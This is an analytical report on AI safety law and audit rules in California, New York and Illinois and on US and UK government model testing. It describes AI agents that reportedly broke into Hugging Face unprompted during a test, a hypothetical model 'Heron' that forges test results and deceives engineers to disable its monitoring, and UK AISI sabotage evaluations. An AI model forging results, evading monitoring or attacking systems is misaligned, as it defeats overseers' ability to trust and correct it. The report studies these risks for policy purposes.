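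The later OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July reportedly worked on their own for days, which looks very much like long-range autonomy. Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. The break-in does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February, but it suggests that OpenAI can no longer rely on a lack of autonomy to avoid the misalignment safeguards for its most capable models.

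Calvin and other experts told Nolan that the models involved in the break-in seemed to have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. The definition was again open to dispute, because it refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and Johnston accepted that the ones used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the rating and said it was conducting a review.

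### What the Attorney General has done since

In February, the office of Attorney General Rob Bonta would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating GPT-5.3-Codex, and it does not appear to have acted publicly on that complaint since. Bonta said the same month that his office was "beefing up" its expertise through an AI oversight programme, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

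The Hugging Face break-in prompted a formal investigation. Around the end of September, California Attorney General Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving its models. His *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) stated that developers must not let their models carry out cyberattacks "during model testing and development" or after release. He sued on November 16.

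The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about how securely it tested its models. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 penalises developers for breaking their own policies and making misleading statements about safety. However, the suit makes its two claims under older, more general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains. The unfair competition law covers "unlawful" business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it.

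The remedies probably explain much of the choice. SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty. Under the general laws, Bonta can seek penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant and also ask a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits. SB 53 expressly does not limit remedies under existing law. A court could conceivably order OpenAI to test its models' behaviour before using or releasing them. Such an order would be closer to a compulsory alignment audit than anything in SB 53, but it would bind only OpenAI, and only if the state won.

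OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the incident and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

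The suit also shows how hard it can be to find out whether a developer has kept its promises. SB 53 gives the state no right to inspect a model or the company's test records, so Attorney General Bonta had to rely on subpoenas. He alleges that OpenAI answered them with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted descriptions of selected incidents. An annual compliance audit could have given him an independent account of whether OpenAI was following its framework, though it would not have shown whether OpenAI's models were aligned.

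## New York's RAISE Act: a release ban dropped and a regulator added

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have banned the release of any frontier model posing an "unreasonable risk" of disaster. The final version, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has no such ban and draws most of its duties from California's SB 53. But it creates a state office that oversees frontier developers and can write rules for them. That office can probably make developers disclose more about their alignment tests, but it probably cannot make them run any.

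### The ban that legislators passed

The New York State Senate passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, almost unanimously on June 12, 2025, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. The bill prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a developer's model had caused or materially enabled in one of two ways. In the first, the harm came through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In the second, the model acted with "no meaningful human intervention" and did something that, if a human did it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. A misaligned model would come under the second. Earlier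 drafts had said "limited human intervention", which would also have covered a model under light supervision.

The ban covered some internal use as well as release, because the bill's definition of "deploy" included using a model. The bill exempted training, developing and evaluating models, so the ban would probably not have stopped OpenAI from running the agents that broke into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test.

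Before deploying a model, the developer also had to adopt and publish a safety protocol that described its testing procedure in detail. The procedure had to cover whether the model "could" evade its developer's or user's control, which is a question about ability. The developer of Heron, the hypothetical model that forges test results, could have answered that question with a capability evaluation.

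The bill's rule on records was more useful for alignment. It required the developer to record its tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the tests, and to keep the records until five years after the model left service. With those records and access to Heron, an outside team could have rebuilt the simulated software company and counted the forgeries itself. But the bill gave the Attorney General a right to see only the protocol, so the developer might have kept the test records private unless a case went to court.

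### Whether "unreasonable risk" was a pass condition

Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* points out that the bill did not specify how much risk would be unreasonable. The bill did not name a test either. Suppose New York had sued to stop the release of Heron, which still forges its results in 2 per cent of runs after retraining. A human who forged results might be guilty of falsifying business records, a crime that requires intent to defraud. The state would still have had to show an unreasonable risk that Heron's misconduct would hurt 100 people or cost $1 billion.

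The two sides' risk estimates could easily have differed by a factor of a thousand. If the state's experts put the chance of a $1 billion loss in Heron's first year at 1 in 1,000 and the developer's experts put it at 1 in 1,000,000, the expected damage would be $1 million by the first estimate and $1,000 by the second. No alignment test available today could show which estimate was right, and the judge would also have had to decide how much risk was reasonable for a useful product.

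The ban would still have had some force. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) described the ban as covering models that the developer "determines" to be too risky, but the bill contains no such condition. A court could have overruled the developer's judgement, and a developer that had never tested for deception would have struggled to defend it. The Attorney General could have sought an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

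Over the years, courts might have defined "unreasonable risk" more precisely, as they have with negligence. But the state would usually have acted only after a release, because developers did not have to send it their test results beforehand. The bill would therefore have banned releases that failed a condition nobody could have checked in advance.

### The audit that legislators cut before the vote

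Legislators, not Governor Kathy Hochul, removed the bill's audit requirement, and they did so before passing it. The Senate's first version, from March 2025, required large developers to hire a third party every year for an "independent audit of compliance". The amended version, S6953-A, kept that requirement, but S6953-B, the version that passed, did not.

This would have been an unusual compliance audit, because the auditor had to check compliance with the whole section of the bill that contained the release ban and report any violations. Doing that properly would have meant considering whether a model already in use posed an unreasonable risk, and so probably looking at the model's test results. A cautious auditor might have confined the report to the developer's procedures, since the bill required only audits "consistent with best practices". Either way, the audit was annual, so a model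 could have been on the market for months before an auditor examined it.

According to MultiState, the requirement had raised concerns about what audits would cost developers and how well they would work. Legislators also dropped the bill's whistleblower protections, which Assembly member Alex Bores's office considered largely redundant given existing labour law. Within a week of the vote, an expert group convened by California Governor Newsom recommended third-party audits, calling transparency and independent risk assessment "essential to align commercial incentives with public welfare".

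### The governor's terms

New York's governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators later pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. According to MultiState, Hochul had used them for roughly one bill in seven, more than any of her predecessors.

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025. In an accompanying memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That description fits the release ban. Legislators could have met the objection by specifying a test and a limit, but the amendment removed the ban altogether. Hochul also argued for consistency, saying that following California created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to GRC Report's *New York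 Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*.

On December 11, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) listed the release ban among the provisions missing from the negotiated version, along with a requirement for detailed safety standards that reasonably reduced the risk of harm.

Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. The original text was due to take effect on March 19, ninety days after she signed it in December. On a literal reading, New York's release ban was therefore in force for eight days, until the amendment moved the effective date to 2027.

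The sponsors presented the final law as stronger than California's. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* emphasises the new office, the developers' fees that fund it, faster incident reports and more detailed safety plans. Some business lawyers see these additions as a problem. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* describes the law as "another unique state standard", in tension with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal one. Safety advocates lost both the release ban and the audit requirement, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* expected them to press for third-party audits again.

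### What the final law requires

The amendment, S8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), repealed and replaced the June text. The table compares the two versions on the six elements of an alignment audit requirement.

| Element | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law from January 1, 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | The developer adopts a protocol, including a testing procedure, before deployment | The developer publishes a transparency report before or at release |
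| Object | Risk of critical harm, including whether the model could evade control | Catastrophic risk, including from models that circumvent oversight during internal use |
| Content | The developer designs its own tests and records them so that others can repeat them | The developer designs its own tests and publishes summaries |
| Independence | None | The developer reports how far outside evaluators were involved, which may be not at all |
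| Pass condition | No "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | None, apart from any that the developer sets itself |
| Consequence | Ban on deployment, injunctions, penalties of up to $10 million and then $30 million | Penalties of up to $1 million and then $3 million, including for breaking one's own framework |

The final law replaces the ban with a legislative finding that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the finding creates no duty.

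The final law also covers fewer companies and models than the June bill, which defined a large developer by its spending on computing. The final law uses California's revenue threshold instead, so a well-funded laboratory with no product to sell yet would escape the heavier duties, however capable its models were. The June bill also covered models trained to imitate a frontier model, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The final law has no such clause, so a cheap imitation of Heron could fall outside it, even though it might well have copied Heron's dishonesty.

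The final law requires faster incident reporting than California's, but for a much narrower range of incidents than New York's legislature had intended. The June bill covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That would probably have included a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, and might have included some alignment test results, since the bill made no exception for behaviour during an evaluation. The final law uses California's definition, which covers neither.

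Developers have 72 hours to report a qualifying incident to New York, starting when they determine that it has happened or learn enough to reasonably believe it has. Suppose Heron's engineers discover on March 1, 2027 that Heron has deceived them in order to switch off its monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. They would have to tell New York by March 4 and California by March 16.

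New York's developers must also describe "in detail" in their frameworks how they "handle" each subject, whereas California's SB 53 requires them to describe how they "approach" it, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two states' framework requirements identical. One of the subjects is the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use. If Heron's developer wrote only that it assesses this risk "where appropriate", New York's Attorney General could argue that the framework was not detailed enough to comply, and seek a penalty for that alone. In California, the same sentence would mainly protect the developer. The "in detail" requirement is the final law's best means of getting alignment tests into frameworks, although a detailed account of capability tests might also satisfy it.

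### What the new office can require

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within New York's Department of Financial Services, will administer the law. Large developers will fund it. The office will receive incident reports and, every three months, summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer may propose another schedule, but the office must agree to it. From 2028, the office will also publish an annual report, which may recommend changes to the law.

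DIGIT may adopt rules to implement the law "as needed", and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. The law's examples include information about past incidents and sending frameworks to the office. The hypothetical rules below show how far this power might extend.

| Possible rule | Is it within the office's power? |
| --- | --- |
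| "Send the office your full framework." | Almost certainly, because the law mentions sending frameworks to the office |
| "State in each transparency report whether you tested the final model for deception, how you did so and what you found." | Probably, because this is a publication requirement |
| "Test the final model for deception before release." | Doubtful |
| "Do not release a model that deceives a supervisor in more than 1% of runs." | Almost certainly not |

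DIGIT could defend the testing rule as a way to implement the duty to describe risk assessments in detail. A developer would answer that the law lets the office ask for more information but has no provision on ordering new tests. The law's history supports the developer's reading, since legislators removed their own release ban in the same amendment that created the office.

The reporting rule could still change what developers do. Heron's developer would have to disclose the 20 forgeries it found in 1,000 runs, or admit that it had not looked. It could redact trade secrets, but a false answer could lead to a penalty. A company that expects to publish such an answer with every model has good reason to run the test, although it could release the model even after a bad result.

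Under the final law's one ban on release, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement must give the company's addresses, main owners and contacts, together with "all the information required by the office". DIGIT might use that phrase to request test results. Even then, the developer would only have to file the results, and the office could not reject the model because of them. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is a small sum for a large developer.

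So far the office has opened a registration portal, told large developers to register by January 1 and given them 30 days after each quarter to file summaries on internal use, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. It does not appear to have proposed any rule on what an assessment must contain. It may not have long to write rules on transparency, because a federal bill described in *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act* would override that part of the law. Attorney General Letitia James, who would sue developers for breaking their frameworks or making false statements, announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

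New York is also building some capacity to test models itself. A new centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Its researchers could audit the alignment of models already on the market, but they would need the developer's permission to examine one before release, because the RAISE Act gives neither the centre nor DIGIT a right of access to models.

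## Illinois's annual audits and California's rules for AI auditors

Illinois has enacted the annual audit requirement that legislators in California and New York cut from their own bills. From January 1, 2028, the largest AI developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own safety framework, but doesn't have to test a model. Even a highly critical report would not stop a release. California passed two laws in September 2026 on who may audit AI companies, but neither requires a company to hire an auditor.

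### What an Illinois auditor checks

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. The Senate had passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). OpenAI endorsed it. Most of the Act follows California's SB 53, including its thresholds and its narrow definition of catastrophic risk.

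The main addition is an annual "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section, Section 10, contains the duties Illinois took from SB 53, which cover frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of risk from internal use and misleading statements. Because a developer must comply with its own framework, the auditor largely checks the developer against promises it wrote itself. The audit requirement that New York deleted would also have covered a ban on risky releases, which Illinois does not have.

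The rule on misleading statements gives an Illinois auditor the best reason to look at test results. If a developer announces that it has found little risk of losing control of a model, the auditor can hardly judge that statement without seeing the developer's test results.

Section 17 also supports a broader reading of the audit requirement. It allows developers to comply by following an equivalent federal law, if Illinois designates one. That law must require audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting", to a standard at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's own. This suggests that legislators thought their audit covered both subjects. But the duty to report incidents is in Section 15, which the auditor doesn't have to check. A developer could reasonably argue that Section 10 defines the audit's scope because it creates the audit.

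Lawyers describe the required audits differently. Mondaq refers to audits "examining model risks and mitigations", while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls them "compliance audits", which is closer to the statute.

### The auditor and the report

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee, which must not depend on the audit's result.

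These rules allow a fairly close relationship between auditor and developer. Accenture runs a joint business group with Anthropic, which might not disqualify it as an auditor if "financial interest" means owning part of the other company. The EU Code also covers operational and management dependence. Even an auditor that has no other business with the developer may want to be hired again. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

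Illinois auditors are entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require them to read the documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The Act doesn't mention access to the model itself. A developer could argue that an auditor needs the test records to check compliance but doesn't need to run tests.

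The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with Section 10. If there were material deviations, the auditor must explain them and recommend improvements, which the developer has no duty to adopt. The auditor must also assess in detail the developer's internal controls, meaning the procedures and senior staff the developer relies on to keep its promises. The auditor must disclose its methods, the kind of information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

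Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It must send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Either office can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety. However, another clause exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records requests. Legislators seem to have expected the state to obtain some of them, perhaps during a lawsuit.

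A developer that skips the audit can be penalized up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The Act sets no penalty for an unfavorable report, but the same penalties apply to a developer that breaks its own framework, and the report could be evidence that it did. California's Attorney General has no such report to use as evidence.

### An audit that follows the calendar

The audit is due once a year, regardless of how many models the developer releases. Suppose the release of Heron, the invented model that forges test results, is delayed to March 1, 2028. The Act requires the developer to hire an auditor "annually" and sets no deadline for the report, so the developer could arguably wait until December 2028 to hire one. If the report arrived on March 15, 2029, the developer would have until April 14 to publish it. By then, customers would have been using Heron for more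 than thirteen months, and a newer model might well have replaced it.

An audit done promptly could come too early to be useful. Illinois law's duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor begin on the same day, so an auditor who arrived in January 2028 would have only a few weeks of compliance to examine.

The Act does not connect the audit to the decision to release a model. As in New York, a large developer must have a disclosure statement on file before deploying a frontier model in the state, but the statement does not have to include an audit report.

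### A poor assessment of Heron

Suppose Heron's developer makes this promise in its framework: "Before each release, we assess the final model for misalignment. Our head of safety approves each assessment." In earlier examples, the developer ran Heron through its simulated software company 1,000 times and found 20 forgeries. This time, to save money, it runs 20 short tasks with no time pressure, sees no forgery and releases Heron.

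The assessment is nearly worthless. Even in the full simulation, where Heron forges results 2 per cent of the time, 20 runs would have about a two-in-three chance (0.98^20) of showing no forgery. The assessment's tasks are easier, so Heron has less reason to cheat on them. At the end of the year, the auditor finds the following.

| Finding | Must it be in the report? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
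| The developer ran the assessment before release | Yes, as part of the account of compliance | The developer kept this promise |
| It used 20 easy tasks | Probably not | The framework promised no number of runs or level of difficulty |
| In 12 runs, Heron's chain of thought mentioned that it was probably in a test | Probably not | The framework did not promise a realistic test |
| The head of safety never approved the assessment | Yes | The developer broke a promise, and its internal controls failed |
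| The transparency report cites "extensive testing" as evidence that loss of control is unlikely | Yes, if the auditor judges it materially misleading | Section 10 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk |

The missing approval would probably be the most prominent finding, although it is a much smaller problem than the test. The developer could fix it by having the head of safety approve the same 20 runs.

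The Act sets only a minimum for the report, so an auditor could criticise the test by adding that 20 easy runs provide very little evidence of a model's honesty. A developer that disliked the criticism could hire a different auditor the next year. The Act also calls for audits consistent with "best practices", and a regulator might argue that a competent auditor therefore has to consider whether an assessment was adequate. But that phrase describes how to conduct a compliance audit and doesn't clearly require an audit of the model.

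As with enforcement under SB 53, the result depends heavily on the framework's wording. If the developer had promised to assess misalignment "using state-of-the-art methods", the 20 easy runs would deviate from the framework, and the auditor would have to report the deviation if it was material. Annual audits make specific promises riskier to break, which also gives developers a reason to make vaguer ones.

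### California's register of auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on September 9, 2026. Starting January 1, 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

A covered audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs in order to comply with state law. SB 53 requires a company to keep the promises in its framework, so an auditor who checked whether Heron's developer had done so would have to register. A researcher who only measured how often Heron lies probably would not. Tests of a company's monitoring are harder to classify. In the spring, a METR employee attacked part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. A similar test might count as a covered audit if the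 company's framework promised that kind of monitoring.

AB 1405 has stricter rules on independence than the Illinois Act. An auditor may not take on a covered audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. This rule would be more likely than Illinois's to cover a relationship like Accenture's with Anthropic. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or seek a job with the company during the audit. They may not assign anyone to the audit who had material responsibility for its subject at the company within the previous 12 months. Licensed accountants can qualify for an exemption from some of these rules. The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

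Each audit report must include its scope and objectives, the results with supporting documents, remedies for any deficiencies and a signed statement of compliance with AB 1405, according to Mondaq. The auditor must also state whether the company "adhered to internal safety standards" and describe the audit's limitations. The description of limitations is particularly useful because an auditor of Heron's developer might have to disclose that nobody had tested Heron independently. The Illinois Act doesn't require a statement of limitations, though a careful reader could infer the lack of independent testing from the methods and reviewed information that auditors must describe.

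### Independent verification organisations

SB 813 creates a voluntary second tier of auditors, called independent verification organisations. To join, an auditor must show expertise in "assessing the risks posed by an AI system or model" and submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). These organisations could develop into alignment auditors, because they must have expertise in assessing models as well as company procedures. But they choose their own methods, and SB 813 doesn't require them to test for deception or hidden goals.

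SB 813 does not require any company to hire an AI auditor, and it expressly does not make an audit a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI model in California.

The original bill would have given these organisations much more power. Under the earlier versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies designated by the Attorney General would have certified models and withdrawn certification from those that no longer met their requirements. The bodies' plans for reducing risk had to cover models acting autonomously or being stolen or copied out of the company. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Certification would have been voluntary, but a developer would have gained this strong legal protection only if its model met the requirements.

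A later version replaced certification with a state commission that would write two sets of standards for auditors. One of these, the "advanced safety standard", would have included criteria for assessing the model's own safety, reliability and robustness, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. Legislators removed the commission and both standards on August 24, 2026. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed those changes but still considered a state scheme for verification organisations premature.

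The remaining benefit is a modest advantage in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Suppose a warehouse uses Heron to test the software in its robots. Heron forges the results, and a robot injures a worker. If the worker sues Heron's developer, the developer could cite its audit as a sign of care. The worker could answer that the auditor never checked whether Heron forges test results, or that the developer ignored the auditor's warning about the danger. So an audit could also help the worker, although Mondaq expects courts to treat it mainly as a point in the developer's favour.

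### Building a profession or giving false assurance

The best argument for compliance audits is that they create steady demand for independent auditors. From 2028, every large frontier developer will have to buy an audit each year. California's legislators had wanted to give the auditing industry time to grow before requiring audits, but an industry grows faster when it has customers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the requirement as a shift from relying on companies' own documents to independent verification.

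Alignment auditors need many of the skills these firms will have to learn, such as protecting a developer's secrets while reading its records, managing conflicts of interest and writing for a regulator. Compliance audits also make promises about alignment more credible. If Heron's developer published a strict limit on deception, an independent auditor would check every year whether the developer had kept to that limit.

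The main argument against them is that people will take a clean audit of the company as evidence that its models are safe. Mondaq's description of the Illinois audits as an examination of "model risks" shows that even lawyers can easily make this mistake. In its article on the California laws, Mondaq advises investors to check whether a company has commissioned an audit and treats the lack of one as a warning sign. An investor who followed that advice might prefer Heron's developer, which had an audit report but tested its model with only 20 easy runs, to a company that had tested its models thoroughly but never hired an auditor.

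The new profession may also develop the wrong skills. Accountants know how to check that the right person approved a document, but designing a situation that might lead a model to lie takes different skills. The Illinois Act at least requires auditors to have worked with technical experts, though it doesn't require those experts to judge whether the developer's tests were adequate.

On balance, compliance audits seem worth having, since without them the public and the state mostly have to take a developer's word that it kept its promises. Illinois could reduce the risk of false assurance fairly easily by requiring every published summary to state whether the auditor tested any model and whether the auditor considered the developer's own tests adequate. Judging those tests would require more technical staff, but it would bring the audit much closer to assessing how the model behaves.

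### Newsom's executive order

On September 18, nine days after he signed the two California laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed them up. The Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria for verification organisations by May 1, 2027, instead of January 1, 2028. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026), the agency has until December 1, 2027 to complete key work on the register of auditors. That is about a year earlier than AB 1405 requires. The order can't bring forward the ban on unregistered auditors, because the date is in the statute, so auditors may be able to register for about a year before they have to.

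The order also asked state agencies and outside experts to recommend stronger laws by November 16. One proposal would place a verification organisation inside each frontier company for regular audits and evaluations, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. Another would have such organisations verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies produce under state law. The experts were also to consider an emergency "kill switch" and a broader definition of reportable incidents that would include the Hugging Face break-in.

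Newsom unveiled the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. It recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment", as summarised in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The table compares these proposals with the audit requirement Illinois has enacted.

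| Element | Illinois audit from 2028 | California proposals of November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | Once a year | During training, development and deployment |
| Object | The developer's compliance with Section 10, including its own framework | Models, tested against state standards for safety and security |
| Content | The auditor chooses methods consistent with auditing standards and best practices | Licensed verifiers write test procedures based on the state's standards |
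| Independence | No financial interest, but the developer picks the auditor | The state licenses auditors and considers assigning them itself |
| Pass condition | None | Depends on standards that the state has yet to write |
| Consequence | Penalties for breaking the law or the framework | Emergency shutdown if there is compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of loss of control |

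If California enacted these proposals, it could come closer to requiring an alignment audit than Illinois does. How close would depend on whether the standards required verifiers to measure how often a model deceives its supervisors, or only to test whether it could build a weapon. The proposed shutdown power is for emergencies, and a model as mildly dishonest as Heron would probably not trigger it.

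The recommendations have no legal force without new legislation. California's legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on frontier AI audits, wants Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using his existing powers, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). In the statement that CalMatters quotes, Becerra promised to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law" but did not mention independent testing.

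## Testing agreements with the US and British governments

The US and British governments test some frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers. Many of the published tests measure what a model can do, but the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also examines how models tend to behave. Its evaluations of Anthropic and OpenAI models come closer to an alignment audit than anything the EU or the American states expressly require. But each developer decides what to do about a bad result.

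### The parties and the terms

Britain got access to AI models before the US did. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed to a voluntary scheme for government institutes to test new models before release, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *UK and US to partner on safety testing AI models*. The British institute, UK AISI, reported in February 2024 that it had started testing.

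The first US agreements followed in August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, which belongs to the Commerce Department.

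On May 5, 2026, CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The parties had renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue under updated memoranda, a spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

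| | United States | Britain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Cohere, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Access | Models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | "Priority technical access" to Google DeepMind's models; less specific promises from OpenAI |
| Stated focus | National security, and the state of international competition in AI | Safety, security and the resilience of society |
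| Duration | Not announced | 36 months for Google DeepMind |
| Legal force | The 2024 memoranda were not binding; NIST did not announce the legal force of the 2026 agreements | Not binding for Google DeepMind or OpenAI |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the 2024 memoranda as non-binding. By its own terms, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* is "voluntary, not legally binding", and so is its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*. The British OpenAI memorandum also states that it does not affect "any binding agreements", so the two sides may also have enforceable contracts, for example on confidentiality, that the public cannot see.

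A company that stopped providing its models would therefore break a promise, but under these memoranda the British government could not ask a court to make it resume. There appears to be no public minimum testing time for either country. A developer could give the testers two months with one model and two days with the next.

The public also learns little about most US results. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released, but NIST did not name the models or report the findings. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other parts of the government may take part. Publishing everything would be unwise when a test shows how a model could help build a weapon, but this secrecy makes it hard to tell whether CAISI tests for misalignment at all.

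### What the governments test

NIST says CAISI evaluates "national security-related capabilities and risks". Its announcement does not mention deception, hidden goals or loss of control, though "risks" is broad enough to include them. Developers often reduce or remove a model's safeguards for these tests. This suits a capability evaluation better than an alignment audit, as does the similar provision in the EU Code.

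British capability tests are easier to follow because UK AISI publishes many of them. Its cybersecurity tests include 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4 per cent of the expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company's network in 2 of 10 attempts. In its evaluation of Mythos Preview, UK AISI cautioned that its simulated networks are easier to attack than many real ones because they have no active defenders.

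These results help a government judge how dangerous GPT-5.5 would be if a criminal used it, but they don't show whether it would attack anyone without being told to.

UK AISI does study that second question. Of the posts it listed on its blog between January and late October 2026, by a rough count, about a dozen concern what models can do, mostly in cybersecurity, and about eight concern how they behave. The second group covers cheating in tests, flattering users, admitting to being an AI, and sabotage. The count excludes unpublished work and doesn't measure the effort put into each project, but it does show that alignment is a regular part of the institute's work.

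### Would Claude sabotage safety research?

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest published example of a British alignment evaluation done before a model's release. It describes tests of whether a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage AI safety research. The researchers ran the same tests on Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

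Each model worked as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company. A second AI model, the evaluator, played the user and made up realistic results for any commands the assistant ran. The researchers used Sonnet 4.5 as the evaluator, so one of the models under test was also running the tests. They built their scenarios by varying four things:

- the purpose of the research, which might be to make a model less inclined to protect itself or simply to make it better at mathematics
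- the task, such as writing training data or summarising experiments
- whether the research would change the assistant itself or a different model
- whether the assistant worked alone or with a user

In one combination, the assistant has to write training data that will make it less inclined to preserve itself. It could sabotage the project by quietly writing bad data. The researchers report results for five sets of such scenarios but do not say how many scenarios there are in total.

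The testers found no clear case of sabotage by any of the four models. An AI grader flagged a small share of runs, but people reviewed some of these and judged every one they reviewed to be a false alarm.

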